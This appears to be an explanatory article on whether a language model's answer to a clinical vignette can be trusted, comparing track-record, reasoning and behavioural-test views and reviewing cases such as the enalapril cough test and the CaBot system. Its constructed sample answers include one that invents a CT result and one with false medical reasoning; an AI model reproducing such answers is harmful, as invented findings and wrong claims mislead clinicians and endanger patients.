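# Can a language model's answer to one clinical vignette be trusted as a diagnosis, and how should its reasoning be judged?

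## The vignette, the answer and the reasons given for it

A clinical vignette is a short written account of a patient that ends in a question, most often "what is the diagnosis?" Medical schools and licensing bodies have long used vignettes to teach and examine doctors. Researchers now also use them to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and some doctors and patients type similar accounts into those chatbots to get an opinion. The model usually names a disease and explains its choice fluently in medical language. Whether that answer should be trusted as a diagnosis depends on several factors, each of which can be sound or flawed independently of the others. The first is the vignette.

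### Where vignettes come from

Many vignettes come from examinations. NBME, the American organisation that develops medical licensing questions, publishes an *Item-Writing Guide*, now in its sixth edition, to teach faculty how to write them. An examination vignette follows a conventional order: age and sex, place of care, symptoms and their duration, history, physical findings, test results. The writer often starts from the correct answer and picks findings that point to it, perhaps adding a few that could lead a weak candidate to a wrong answer. The patient's story is reliable, and the vignette includes every fact the candidate needs. Teaching manuals use similar vignettes, with textbook features for beginners and some unusual features for specialists.

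Published case reports are a rougher source of vignettes. Doctors tend to write up a patient because the disease was rare or the diagnosis difficult. For *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 98,994 open-access reports and kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", a sign that the doctors had discussed alternatives. A language model then rewrote each report as a vignette that stopped before giving the diagnosis away. Further filtering, also by language models, left 14,489 cases. Four physicians reviewed a random 100 and judged that in 92% the final diagnosis was faithful to the report and a reader could reasonably infer it from the vignette. The reference answer, meaning the diagnosis that the case's author or a panel counts as correct, can therefore be wrong too.

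The origin of a vignette also affects how hard it is. By 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MedQA, a collection of licensing-examination questions. The best model that Wu and colleagues tested on their case reports, OpenAI's o3, named the right disease at the first attempt in 47% of cases. Newer models have replaced o3, so that figure is a poor guide to current ability, but the size of the gap suggests that a model's accuracy depends heavily on which vignettes are used.

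For any vignette, somebody has already done part of the diagnostic work by examining the patient, deciding which findings were worth recording and leaving out the rest.

### What a model returns

A constructed vignette, which describes no real patient, will serve as the example throughout:

> A 61-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with breathlessness that began suddenly an hour ago. She had a right knee replacement nine days ago. Her pulse is 118 beats a minute and her oxygen saturation is 91%. Her temperature is normal and her lungs sound clear. Her right calf is swollen and tender. What is the diagnosis?

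The reference answer is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. The calf matters because such a clot typically starts in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis (Kohli, 2026, *First AHA/ACC acute pulmonary embolism guideline*).

A model's response to the vignette can have up to four parts. The label is the name of the disease alone. The differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, including dangerous ones that a doctor must exclude. Here it might list embolism first, followed by pneumonia, a heart attack and a collapsed lung. The stated reasoning is any explanation the model writes with its answer, which may be a short rationale, a visible chain of thought or a summary of hidden reasoning. Some responses also state a confidence level, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certainly". A user who types only the closing question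 may get just a label and two sentences of explanation.

### How a diagnosis differs from a label

In a hospital, naming the disease is one step in a longer process. *The Diagnostic Process* (2015), from the US National Academies, describes a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, then repeat these steps until they judge that they know enough. The working diagnosis may be one disease or a differential, which is a list of possible diseases, and the probabilities change as findings arrive. Clinicians don't need to be certain before they treat. They try to reduce uncertainty enough to choose well, and the patient's response to treatment is further evidence.

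For the woman with the swollen calf, the next step depends on the probability of embolism. Endovascular Today's *AHA/ACC Issue First Acute PE Guidelines With New Clinical Classification System* summarises the 2026 guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. If the probability before testing is below 50%, the guideline recommends a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment that clots shed as they break down, followed by imaging if the level is high. Above 50%, doctors go straight to imaging, normally a CT scan of the lung arteries. Recent surgery raises the probability, and since her calf is also swollen, most doctors would send her straight for the scan. They might also start an anti-clotting drug before the result comes back, after weighing the risk of bleeding into her nine-day-old wound. The answer "pulmonary embolism" alone is not enough to decide which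 test to use or whether to start treatment early. If the scan shows clear arteries, the doctors drop the working diagnosis and look again at her heart and lungs.

A model that answers a vignette can reassess the patient only if the user returns with new findings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their dataset, which describes each patient at a single point in time and then requires a final diagnosis.

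Someone also has to answer for a diagnosis. The same researchers point out that physicians need to give coherent rationales to obtain informed consent, meet the accepted standard of care, inform colleagues and keep useful records. A doctor who tells this woman that she has an embolism can expect to defend the claim to her, to the surgeon who operated on her knee and possibly to a court. Nobody has to defend a chatbot's answer in this way until a clinician adopts it.

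### Four responses to the woman with the swollen calf

The label can be right or wrong, and so can the reasoning. The four constructed responses below cover the combinations.

| Name | Response | Label | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sound embolism answer | Pulmonary embolism. Recent knee surgery raises the risk of a clot in the leg, and the swollen, tender calf suggests one. A clot that has travelled to the lungs would explain sudden breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen with clear lungs. She needs an urgent CT scan to confirm it. | Right | Sound |
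| The phantom-scan answer | Pulmonary embolism. Her CT scan shows a clot in the right pulmonary artery, which explains the breathlessness and the low oxygen. The scan settles the diagnosis. | Right | Unsound |
| The thrombosis answer | Deep vein thrombosis of the right leg. A swollen, tender calf nine days after knee surgery makes a clot in the leg likely, and ultrasound can confirm it. Her breathlessness may mean that part of the clot has reached the lungs, so she also needs an urgent chest scan. | Wrong | Sound |
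| The pneumonia answer | Pneumonia. Breathlessness and low oxygen after an operation point to a lung infection. The swollen calf rules out pulmonary embolism, because the clot is still in the leg. | Wrong | Unsound |

The answer that cites a CT scan gets the medicine right, since a clot on a scan would settle the diagnosis, but the vignette doesn't include a scan. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, class a plausible but undocumented finding about a patient as an unsupported claim. They allow inferences that go beyond the record if these are clinically defensible and suitably qualified. Under their rubric, an answer could say that the woman's calf suggests a clot, but not that her CT scan shows one. The invented result is also more dangerous because it sounds conclusive, and a doctor who believed it might cancel the scan she needs.

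A grader who compares only labels would mark the thrombosis answer wrong, although the facts it cites are in the case, its medicine is correct and a doctor who followed it would order the right chest scan. Some panels might give it credit because the two clots are stages of one illness, and the argument would then be about the reference answer. Sound reasoning can also lead to the wrong disease, because the findings in a vignette make a diagnosis probable without guaranteeing it. If the woman's scan had shown clear arteries and a patch of early pneumonia, the soundly reasoned embolism answer would have been wrong.

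The pneumonia answer is wrong on the medical facts. A clot in the leg is the usual source of a pulmonary embolism, so it is evidence for one. The response also does not address the normal temperature and clear lungs.

### Four questions about one answer

People who ask whether a model "got it right" may mean any of four questions. One is whether the label is correct, which is judged by comparing it with the reference answer. Both embolism responses match it.

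Reasoning is sound when the facts it uses are in the case, its medical claims are true, and its steps support the conclusion, even if they don't prove it. Jiang and colleagues propose a rubric for judging whether each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point. They argue that a correct answer with materially invalid reasoning should score poorly. They have not yet tested whether different raters would reach the same scores with the rubric.

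Faithful reasoning reports what actually led the model to its answer, whether or not it is sound. In the embolism answer, whose reasoning is sound, the model may have used the calf, the pulse and the clear lungs as described. Or it may have produced "embolism" because vignettes that mention recent knee surgery and sudden breathlessness nearly always have that diagnosis, and then written an argument to fit. That would be a shortcut, meaning that the model relied on a cue that often accompanies the right answer instead of on the clinical evidence. Both routes could produce the same paragraph, so tests of faithfulness change the case or the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. The reasoning for the pneumonia answer could be faithful even though it is unsound, because the false claim about leg clots may be what led the model to that answer.

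An answer can be correct and well argued but still overconfident. Suppose the sound embolism answer had ended with "99% certain". No one has yet scanned this woman, and the findings do not justify that number. Overconfidence can be measured over many answers by checking calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right.

Much of the literature conflates some of these. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) separate the "reasoning outcome", the event of reaching a conclusion, from "reasoning behaviour", the flow of logic that leads there, and complain that most researchers examine only the outcome. The complaint is fair, but reasoning behaviour in their sense is a property of the system, and a written explanation is evidence about it only to the extent that the explanation is faithful. Jiang and colleagues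 grade only what they call expressed clinical reasoning, the reasoning that a reader can observe in the response, and make no claim about the process inside the model.

### How models now produce their reasons

A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens, each of which depends on the text before it. Some years ago, researchers found that a model often did better on hard problems if the prompt told it to set out intermediate steps before answering. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. Sim and Chen describe "large reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1 series, which developers now train to reason at length before they commit to an answer. Such a model may therefore write several pages of reasoning about the woman's embolism before it starts its reply.

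Users of several leading products never see those pages. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return no reasoning text by default. The guide also says that some of these models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and provides a summary on request, according to the version of its *Reasoning models* guide written for GPT-5.5. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, says that only summaries are available, and only if the developer switches them on.

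One answer about the woman's breathlessness can thus come with three texts: the hidden working, a summary of the working, and the explanation in the reply. These may differ. For example, the phantom scan could appear in the working but not the summary, or only in the explanation. Wu and colleagues could score the reasoning of the open model DeepSeek-R1, whose full trace they had, but not that of o3, because OpenAI did not release its trace. Access to the raw text would help a grader find unsound steps, but it would not by itself establish faithfulness, since even a plausible chain of thought can be an inaccurate account of what produced the answer.

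### From the record to the answer, and from the answer to the system

Suppose that a model has named the right disease in 900 of 1,000 earlier vignettes about breathless patients. A doctor who accepts its answer about this woman because of that record does not need to read its explanation. The inference is reliable only if her case resembles the earlier ones in the ways that affect accuracy. With only the record to go on, the doctor would also have to give the sound embolism answer and the pneumonia answer the same 90% chance of being correct.

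A doctor who reads the sound answer about embolism and finds nothing to correct may conclude from this one answer that the model is good at diagnosis. That conclusion holds only if the answer is typical of what the model produces. But sudden breathlessness with a swollen calf after knee surgery is close to the textbook picture of embolism, so even a mediocre system might diagnose it correctly. Jiang and colleagues similarly say that each of their scores is a judgement about one response to one case and prompt, not direct evidence of general clinical competence.

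In everyday use, a doctor can easily make both inferences in turn. The doctor concludes from one impressive answer that the model is reliable, then trusts its answer about the next patient for that reason, although nobody has measured how often the model is right.

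## Three views of what makes such an answer trustworthy

A doctor who acts on the embolism answer needs a reason to think it is correct, and people who study medical AI disagree about what that reason should be. On the track-record view, it should be the system's measured accuracy on similar cases. On the reasoning view, a good record is not enough, and the reasoning given with the answer must also be sound. On the behavioural-test view, the model's written reasons cannot show that an answer is trustworthy, and only its behaviour when someone changes the case can.

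The dispute began before chatbots, when critics asked whether a doctor could responsibly use programs that read scans or scored a patient's risk without explaining the result. Language models give reasons on request, which answers that complaint but raises a new one. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) describe both problems in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*: a prediction can be accurate but hard to scrutinise, and an explanation can persuade while giving little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

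### The track-record view

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for more than fifty years, but its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they believed on theoretical grounds that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

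Defenders of the track-record view argue from this history that evidence that a procedure works is enough to justify using it, because tested results in medicine are often more secure than the theories that explain them. They treat a diagnostic model as one more procedure and base trust in it on how often it is right, which researchers can measure. In their view, an explanation of a single answer adds little to that measurement, because nobody can confirm that the explanation is true of the model. They add that human experts are opaque too, since an experienced clinician often can't say exactly how a patient's age and other illnesses affected the decision.

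In the blog post *A Plea to the Labs*, Tangent, who works in a hospital, argues that all that matters in medicine is identifying the patient's disease or, if that is not yet possible, doing what will reveal it. Tangent dismisses HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, as a measure of some doctors' views on how to think about a case.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a philosophical form that they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilists think that a belief has justification if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff may believe that today's dose is right, without following the calculation, because the program gets doses right most of the time. The evidence for its reliability comes from several indicators:

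- comparison of the program's output with known solutions and experimental data
- checks that a result does not depend on some quirk of the model
- the history of successes and failures with such systems
- the judgement of experts

They also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. Suppose a second program reports which features of a mole led the first one to call it a melanoma. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, which is just as opaque, and a third program that explained the second would need the same justification. A language model's rationale seems open to the same objection, since the same network produced both the diagnosis and the reasons.

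Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam were similarly sceptical in 2021. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports their view that explanations could help people understand a system in general but not decide whether to trust its result for one patient. Users often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense in that case, and they fall back on unwarranted intuition. Babic and colleagues call what users gain "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Cinà and colleagues reply that the worry applies mainly to images. If a program highlights part of a scan, a doctor may see a kidney there without knowing whether the program detected a kidney. An item in a health record, such as a glucose level, has a plain meaning that a clinician can assess. So does a swollen calf in a vignette, although a reader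 who knows that the calf is relevant still doesn't know whether it influenced the model.

A doctor who holds the track-record view would set aside the model's explanation of the breathless woman's diagnosis and ask how often the model names the right disease in cases like hers. If reading the explanation helps, doctors who read it should make fewer mistakes than doctors who see only the diagnosis, and a trial could measure the difference.

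Even a trustworthy diagnosis does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. The woman's doctors face a similar choice about whether to give an anti-clotting drug, which might save her or make her wound bleed. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) emphasize this gap between a justified belief and a justified action in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

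The most serious problem for this view is deciding which cases count as "cases like hers". She is a breathless emergency patient, a surgical patient and a woman over sixty, and the model's accuracy may differ between these groups. Suppose it is right about 90% of all breathless patients, 98% of those with a swollen leg after surgery, and 75% of those whose vignette came from a busy doctor instead of an examiner. All three figures could be accurate, and the record alone does not determine which one applies to her. Narrowing the group until it fits her exactly would leave no earlier cases to count.

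Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* discusses a doctor who thinks that a patient has a 10% chance of a stroke within five years. Even if the 10% is a degree of belief about this patient rather than a frequency in some group, the doctor must still decide which facts should constrain it.

Holders of the track-record view can partly reply by collecting better records. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, bases trust on performance but calls for results in each clinically relevant subgroup and warnings where predictions are less reliable. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that scale helps mitigate the problem for anyone who makes predictions about many people at once. For instance,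 a hospital with thousands of graded answers could check a model in many overlapping groups and correct it where it does badly. But Roth and Tolbert distinguish this from estimating one individual's probability, which is what the woman's doctor has to do.

Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies from place to place, citing Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that advised on cancer treatment and was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they treat trust as a matter of degree and accept measures of uncertainty as a further indicator. They also require physicians to judge whether an output is reasonable, which is a large concession to the reasoning view.

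A record is also of little use to someone who has never seen it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that if reliabilism is to guide action, the person who acts must have access to the justification, and that this typically requires institutions to divide the work. A hospital can test a model and tell its doctors what it found, but a patient who types symptoms into a chatbot at home usually has no such help.

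A single accuracy percentage counts every error equally. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, responds to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that an egregious error should affect how we assess a system's reliability, even if it is rare. Mistaking an embolism for a panic attack would be such an error. Evaluators can count these errors separately, but they may need a very large test to find any.

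Cinà and colleagues question the comparison with drugs. They argue that hospitals allow only specialists to operate X-ray machines because some understanding of a complex device helps people control the ways it can fail. Durán and Jongsma point out that physicians use MRI scanners they can't fully explain and are still responsible for the results. The two positions are compatible if the understanding people need is mostly knowing when the machine goes wrong. Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between thorough testing and an explanation, since a hospital can demand both.

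### The reasoning view

In a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It also ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was accurate, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their risk of death. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could safely go home would have discharged patients with asthma who needed that treatment.

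Defenders of the track-record view reply that a good record on one task does not justify using a model for another, and that the hospital should have tested the model on the decision it meant to make. Those who favor the reasoning view answer that a doctor who saw the association with asthma could tell something was wrong before any test.

They argue from cases like this that a model can reach the right diagnosis through a shortcut, which will fail when a patient departs from the usual pattern. A good track record does not rule this out, because the tested cases may all have fitted the pattern. However, a clinician can check the model's written reasons against the patient's findings and medical knowledge. They conclude that an answer deserves trust only if its reasons pass this check.

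*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compares such a model to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in multiple-choice exams, but will fail when the answer depends on a subtle finding in a heart tracing.

*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) uses an example examination question that closely resembles the case of the woman with the new knee. An 80-year-old woman suddenly becomes breathless shortly after an operation on a broken hip. She is also feverish and drowsy, with tiny red spots on her chest. The reference answer is fat embolism, in which fat released from the bone marrow reaches the lungs. A model that had learned only that sudden breathlessness after bone or joint surgery means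 a blood clot would diagnose the woman with the new knee correctly but get this case wrong.

Savage and colleagues prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to reason in ways that resemble a doctor's, for example by setting out a differential diagnosis before choosing. They proposed that physicians could read the model's rationale to judge whether its answer was likely to be correct. To test this, two physicians checked 100 rationales for inaccuracies and faulty logic. They found such errors in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

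That gap is large enough to be useful. GPT-4 answered 78% of the examination questions correctly with this prompt. If the same rates held across all the questions, an answer would have about an 89% chance of being right when a physician found no error in its rationale, and about a 50% chance when the physician found one.

Medical educators often grade a student's reasoning separately from the final diagnosis, because a student who guessed right about one patient may guess wrong about the next. The rubric that Jiang and colleagues propose applies the same principle to language models.

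On this view, the doctor should read the response before deciding how far to trust its diagnosis. The answer that cites a nonexistent scan would fail even though its diagnosis is correct, while the thrombosis answer would still be worth acting on.

But readers can mistake good prose for good reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. It notes that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson where a doctor would spot the flaw. Doctors miss flaws too, and the physicians in Savage and colleagues' test found nothing wrong with 35% of the rationales for wrong answers. The test withheld the original question from them to imitate a physician who has not examined the patient, so they could not have noticed an invented CT scan.

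Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest evaluating a model's reasons as arguments, without assuming that those reasons describe how the model reached its answer. A system might set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The argument that surgery, a swollen calf and clear lungs point to an embolism is equally good whether it comes from a chatbot or a colleague. A doctor who has checked every step believes the diagnosis because of the findings and doesn't have to trust the model.

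This works only to the extent that the doctor can check the rationale. Confirming what a rationale contains is easier than noticing what it leaves out, and a doctor who consulted the model because the case was too difficult may be unable to do either. Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim is hard to reconcile with treating the explanation as an argument that stands on its own, except where the doctor can't check the whole argument.

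### The behavioural-test view

Savage and colleagues' prompts also show how easily someone can write different reasons for the same diagnosis. They contain five rationales for diagnosing the 80-year-old with fat embolism. One goes almost directly from the findings to the diagnosis, and another first lists six possible causes. A third matches her signs to the disease, and a fourth explains how marrow fat blocks small blood vessels. The last starts with a probability of 0.05% and raises it finding by finding to 60%.

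When GPT-4 followed these styles on the test questions, its accuracy stayed between 72% and 78%, and none of the four medical styles differed significantly from ordinary step-by-step prompting. Savage and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been as accurate as the vignettes allowed, or that its way of reasoning may differ from a doctor's. They also suggest that it may have reached its answers in some other way and then explained them in the style the prompt requested.

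The last possibility worries people who hold the behavioural-test view. They rely on a distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) between faithful explanations, which describe what the program did, and plausible ones, which convince people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a program trained on explanations that people wrote learns to produce convincing ones, but these may not describe what the program did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct.

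On this view, a language model can write a plausible rationale for almost any answer, and readers can judge only its plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls models' explanations of their own answers "plausible by default" and suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. But however well the model writes, anyone can change the case and see whether the answer changes. Evidence about what the model relies on must therefore come from its behaviour.

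In one such test, called erasure, the tester removes the parts of the input that the explanation treats as most important and checks whether the answer changes. Removing unimportant parts should make no difference. Someone who doubted the sound embolism answer could delete the swollen calf and the knee operation. They could also replace the clear lungs and normal temperature with crackles and a fever, which ought to move pneumonia up the list. Moving the operation and the swelling to the left leg should not change the answer.

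On this view, a good explanation gives the doctor little reason to trust the answer until someone has run tests like these. Bolla and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as "hypotheses about reasoning rather than evidence of reasoning".

One objection is that nobody can do this testing at the bedside of a woman whose oxygen saturation is 91%. For each examination question, Bolla and colleagues ran the model ten times on the original wording, then deleted five cited concepts one at a time, and then tried three paraphrases. A computer can run these queries quickly, but a person must check that every variant still describes a possible patient and decide what each result means.

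The results can be hard to interpret. If the tester deletes only the finding about the woman's calf, embolism remains the best diagnosis, because she still has sudden breathlessness and clear lungs after an operation. An unchanged answer would therefore not show that the model had not used the calf finding. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that erasure tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently, which is not true of language models. A model can also give different answers to identical input, or change its answer because of a missing comma, so a change may not be due to the deleted finding. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and calls validating them an open problem.

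Holders of the view can reply that most of the testing should happen before any doctor uses the model. A developer or hospital could run the tests on many vignettes. The doctor would then be relying on a record again, this time of how the model responds to altered cases, and would still have to ask whether the woman resembles the patients in it. A doctor with time could also try one or two changes by hand, and an answer that stayed the same after a decisive finding changed would be a useful warning. Jacovi and Goldberg allow for such partial evidence. They think perfect faithfulness will probably never be found, and ask researchers to measure whether explanations are faithful enough for particular tasks or kinds of input.

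Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system that supports the reasoning view. It highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights show nothing about how the system works. Written rationales could help doctors in the same way if errors in them tend to accompany wrong answers, as they did in Savage and colleagues' sample, but whether the rationales help enough has to be measured.

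### Where the views part

Five factual questions separate the views.

1. **How much does one answer reveal about the system that produced it?** Holders of the track-record view expect it to reveal very little. On the reasoning view, a single invented scan is already a reason for concern. A behavioural tester would want to see what happens when the vignette changes.
2. **How well does accuracy on earlier cases predict accuracy on the next one?** If accuracy holds up across hospitals, groups of patients and ways of writing the case, a doctor can rely heavily on the record. If it varies widely, the doctor needs some further evidence about this answer.
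3. **How often does a right label come with unsound reasoning?** If this is rare, checking the reasons of a model with a good record will seldom change a doctor's mind. If it is common, and those answers tend to fail when the case changes, accuracy figures overstate what the model can do with unusual patients.
4. **Can graders tell sound reasoning from unsound reasoning?** The reasoning view depends on readers who catch errors and broadly agree about them. If fluent writing regularly misleads even experts, their approval adds little to the record.
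5. **Did the stated reasons produce the answer?** If they usually do, reading a rationale is a cheap way to learn what the model relies on. If they often do not, a doctor can still assess the argument on its merits, but cannot use it to predict how the model will treat a different patient.

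## What a single case can and cannot show

People often argue about medical chatbots using a single case. A doctor posts a vignette that a model got wrong, or a patient describes how a chatbot explained an illness that had puzzled specialists. Such stories can all be true, even of the same model, so the important question is how much we can learn about a model from any one of them.

### A cough that began before the drug

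In September 2025, Peter Farag, an internist, gave eight chatbots a short case about a cough. Polevikov (2026) published the prompt and the results in *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs*.

The prompt tells the model to act as a lung specialist. A woman with a history of asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. She went to her doctor for a regular check-up and forgot to mention the cough. The doctor found high blood pressure and prescribed enalapril. The model must determine what triggered the cough and ask for clarification until it is confident.

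Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug well known for causing a dry cough. But the woman was already coughing when she received the prescription, so the drug cannot have started the cough. Farag's reference answer is silent reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn.

All eight models named enalapril as the cause of the woman's cough, and none asked a question. Farag had expected them to rule out the drug, ask about heartburn, learn that she had none, and then miss the silent form of reflux. Some models kept their answer even after being told to write out a timeline. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded at one point that the cough came before the first dose, but then ignored this. Some models advised stopping enalapril, which would have left the woman's blood pressure untreated and done nothing about the cause of her cough.

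In March 2026 Farag gave the same prompt to 13 models, most of them new releases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time. Grok 4.20, a test version from xAI that runs several copies of itself and has them debate, was right on some runs. The other eleven, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were wrong every time, and most of them still named enalapril. Newer versions of several of these models have since come out, so the results are a poor guide to what a chatbot would answer today.

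### How well the demonstration holds up

Calling enalapril the trigger is a clear error given the order of events, though the drug might have made an existing cough worse.

The case for reflux is much weaker, since the only detail in the prompt that makes it more likely is the weight gain. BMJ Best Practice's *Evaluation of chronic cough* (2026) lists asthma and reflux among the four conditions behind most chronic coughs in non-smoking adults who have a normal chest X-ray and take no ACE inhibitor. This woman has a history of asthma. Her cough has lasted two months, barely over the guide's eight-week threshold for a chronic cough, and shorter coughs most often follow an infection, according to the guide.

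A model that answered "silent reflux" from the prompt alone would therefore have been guessing. The best reply would have ruled out enalapril and then asked about heartburn, wheezing and recent colds. A grader who accepted only Farag's reference answer would give full marks to a lucky guess and none to a response that ruled out enalapril and suggested asthma.

The figures for Grok are hard to interpret. Farag ran the prompt on it 40 times. Polevikov reports that no debate shorter than 25 seconds reached the right answer, and that the success rate was 2.5% for debates under 33 seconds and 97.5% for longer ones. These cannot be the success rates of two groups that together make up 40 runs, because each percentage requires a group of at least 40. If they are shares of all 40 runs, with one correct answer before 33 seconds and 39 after, then Grok was right every time, but Polevikov writes that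 it fell into the trap more often than not. Longer debates may well have helped, but the published numbers are not enough to tell by how much.

Polevikov founded a health-AI company, FixHealth.ai, and two others before it. Farag advises his own company on clinical AI tools and enjoys designing medical prompts to challenge language models. People who build specialised medical software may gain when general chatbots look bad. The enalapril error is still real, but this possible interest is a reason to ask how many other prompts Farag tried, which the article leaves out. However, he predicted that the models would get the drug right, so he probably did not write the vignette to catch this mistake.

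The demonstration tested many models on only one case. Developers train their models on much the same text, in which dry coughs and ACE inhibitors often appear together, so eight matching errors are much weaker evidence than errors on eight different patients. Broader testing suggests the failure was more than a fluke. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, cite an evaluation of 11 models on seven medical benchmarks, in which most of the remaining errors came from faulty reasoning about causes and timing rather than missing knowledge.

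### A patient helped by ChatGPT

In 2017 surgeons removed about six feet of intestine from Matthew Williams, a software engineer whose bowel had twisted. Afterwards he had severe diarrhoea almost every time he ate. He saw eight clinicians over the next few years, and none could explain it. In 2023 he told ChatGPT which parts of his bowel he had lost and asked why certain foods made him ill. Its answer listed three possible triggers: fatty foods, fermentable fibres and foods high in oxalate, a compound found in spinach, almonds and chocolate. He then asked for a list of high-oxalate foods, and the list included all the foods that had made him sickest. A nutritionist designed a diet around oxalate, and his symptoms improved.

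Most anecdotes about treatments are weak evidence, because people often recover anyway or credit the wrong cause. *When Anecdotes Provide Strong Evidence* (Greenberg and M., 2025) sets out conditions under which an anecdote can be strong evidence, such as that the problem had lasted a long time, other treatments had failed, and the improvement was large, quick and lasting. When these hold, the improvement is much more likely if the treatment works than if it does not. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the Bayes factor.

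Williams's story meets several of the conditions, so it is decent evidence that the diet helped him. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because ChatGPT made three suggestions and so had three chances to be right, and because nobody has counted the patients who typed in similar histories and got nothing useful.

A success story can also seem impressive because the care before it was poor. In *AI will beat your doctor but a NYTimes story and NatMed paper ain't it*, Prasad makes this complaint about a report in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors had apparently missed heart failure in a breathless 45-year-old smoker until a program that reads heart tracings prompted the scan that found it. Prasad thinks AI already diagnoses better than many doctors, but objects that any competent doctor should have ordered the scan, because the man's tracing was plainly abnormal and a blood marker of heart damage was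 raised. The report also omitted the marker's value, which readers would need in order to judge how obvious the diagnosis was.

### CaBot in the New England Journal of Medicine

Since 1923 the *New England Journal of Medicine* has printed teaching cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. An outside expert receives the facts of a difficult case and reasons towards a diagnosis before the patient's doctors reveal the answer. In October 2025 the journal printed an AI system's differential diagnosis beside the expert's for the first time.

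*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, Dr. CaBot, which comes from Harvard Medical School. A language model, originally OpenAI's o3, receives the case and, as examples of expert reasoning, two similar cases from a collection of more than 6,000. It then searches 1.6 million medical journal abstracts up to 25 times and writes a discussion with citations. Five physicians read 62 discussions, half by CaBot and half by the journal's experts, and misjudged who had written them 74% of the time.

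The patient in the journal was a 36-year-old man with abdominal pain, fever and low blood oxygen. CaBot and the expert, Gurpreet Dhaliwal of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), worked independently, using the same case description and initial scans, according to NEJM Clinician, a sister publication. The editors printed CaBot's text with any errors left in and warned readers that nobody had analysed it for correctness.

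Accounts of the result conflict. Caruso, in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, an article for Harvard Medical School, reports that CaBot "reached a comparable final diagnosis". UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2025), a newsletter on diagnosis, calls Dhaliwal correct and CaBot incorrect. Harvard built CaBot and UCSF employs Dhaliwal, so neither institution is neutral. Both accounts could be accurate if CaBot named a disease close to the reference answer. The disagreement would then be about how close a diagnosis must be to count as correct, as with the thrombosis answer for the woman with the swollen calf.

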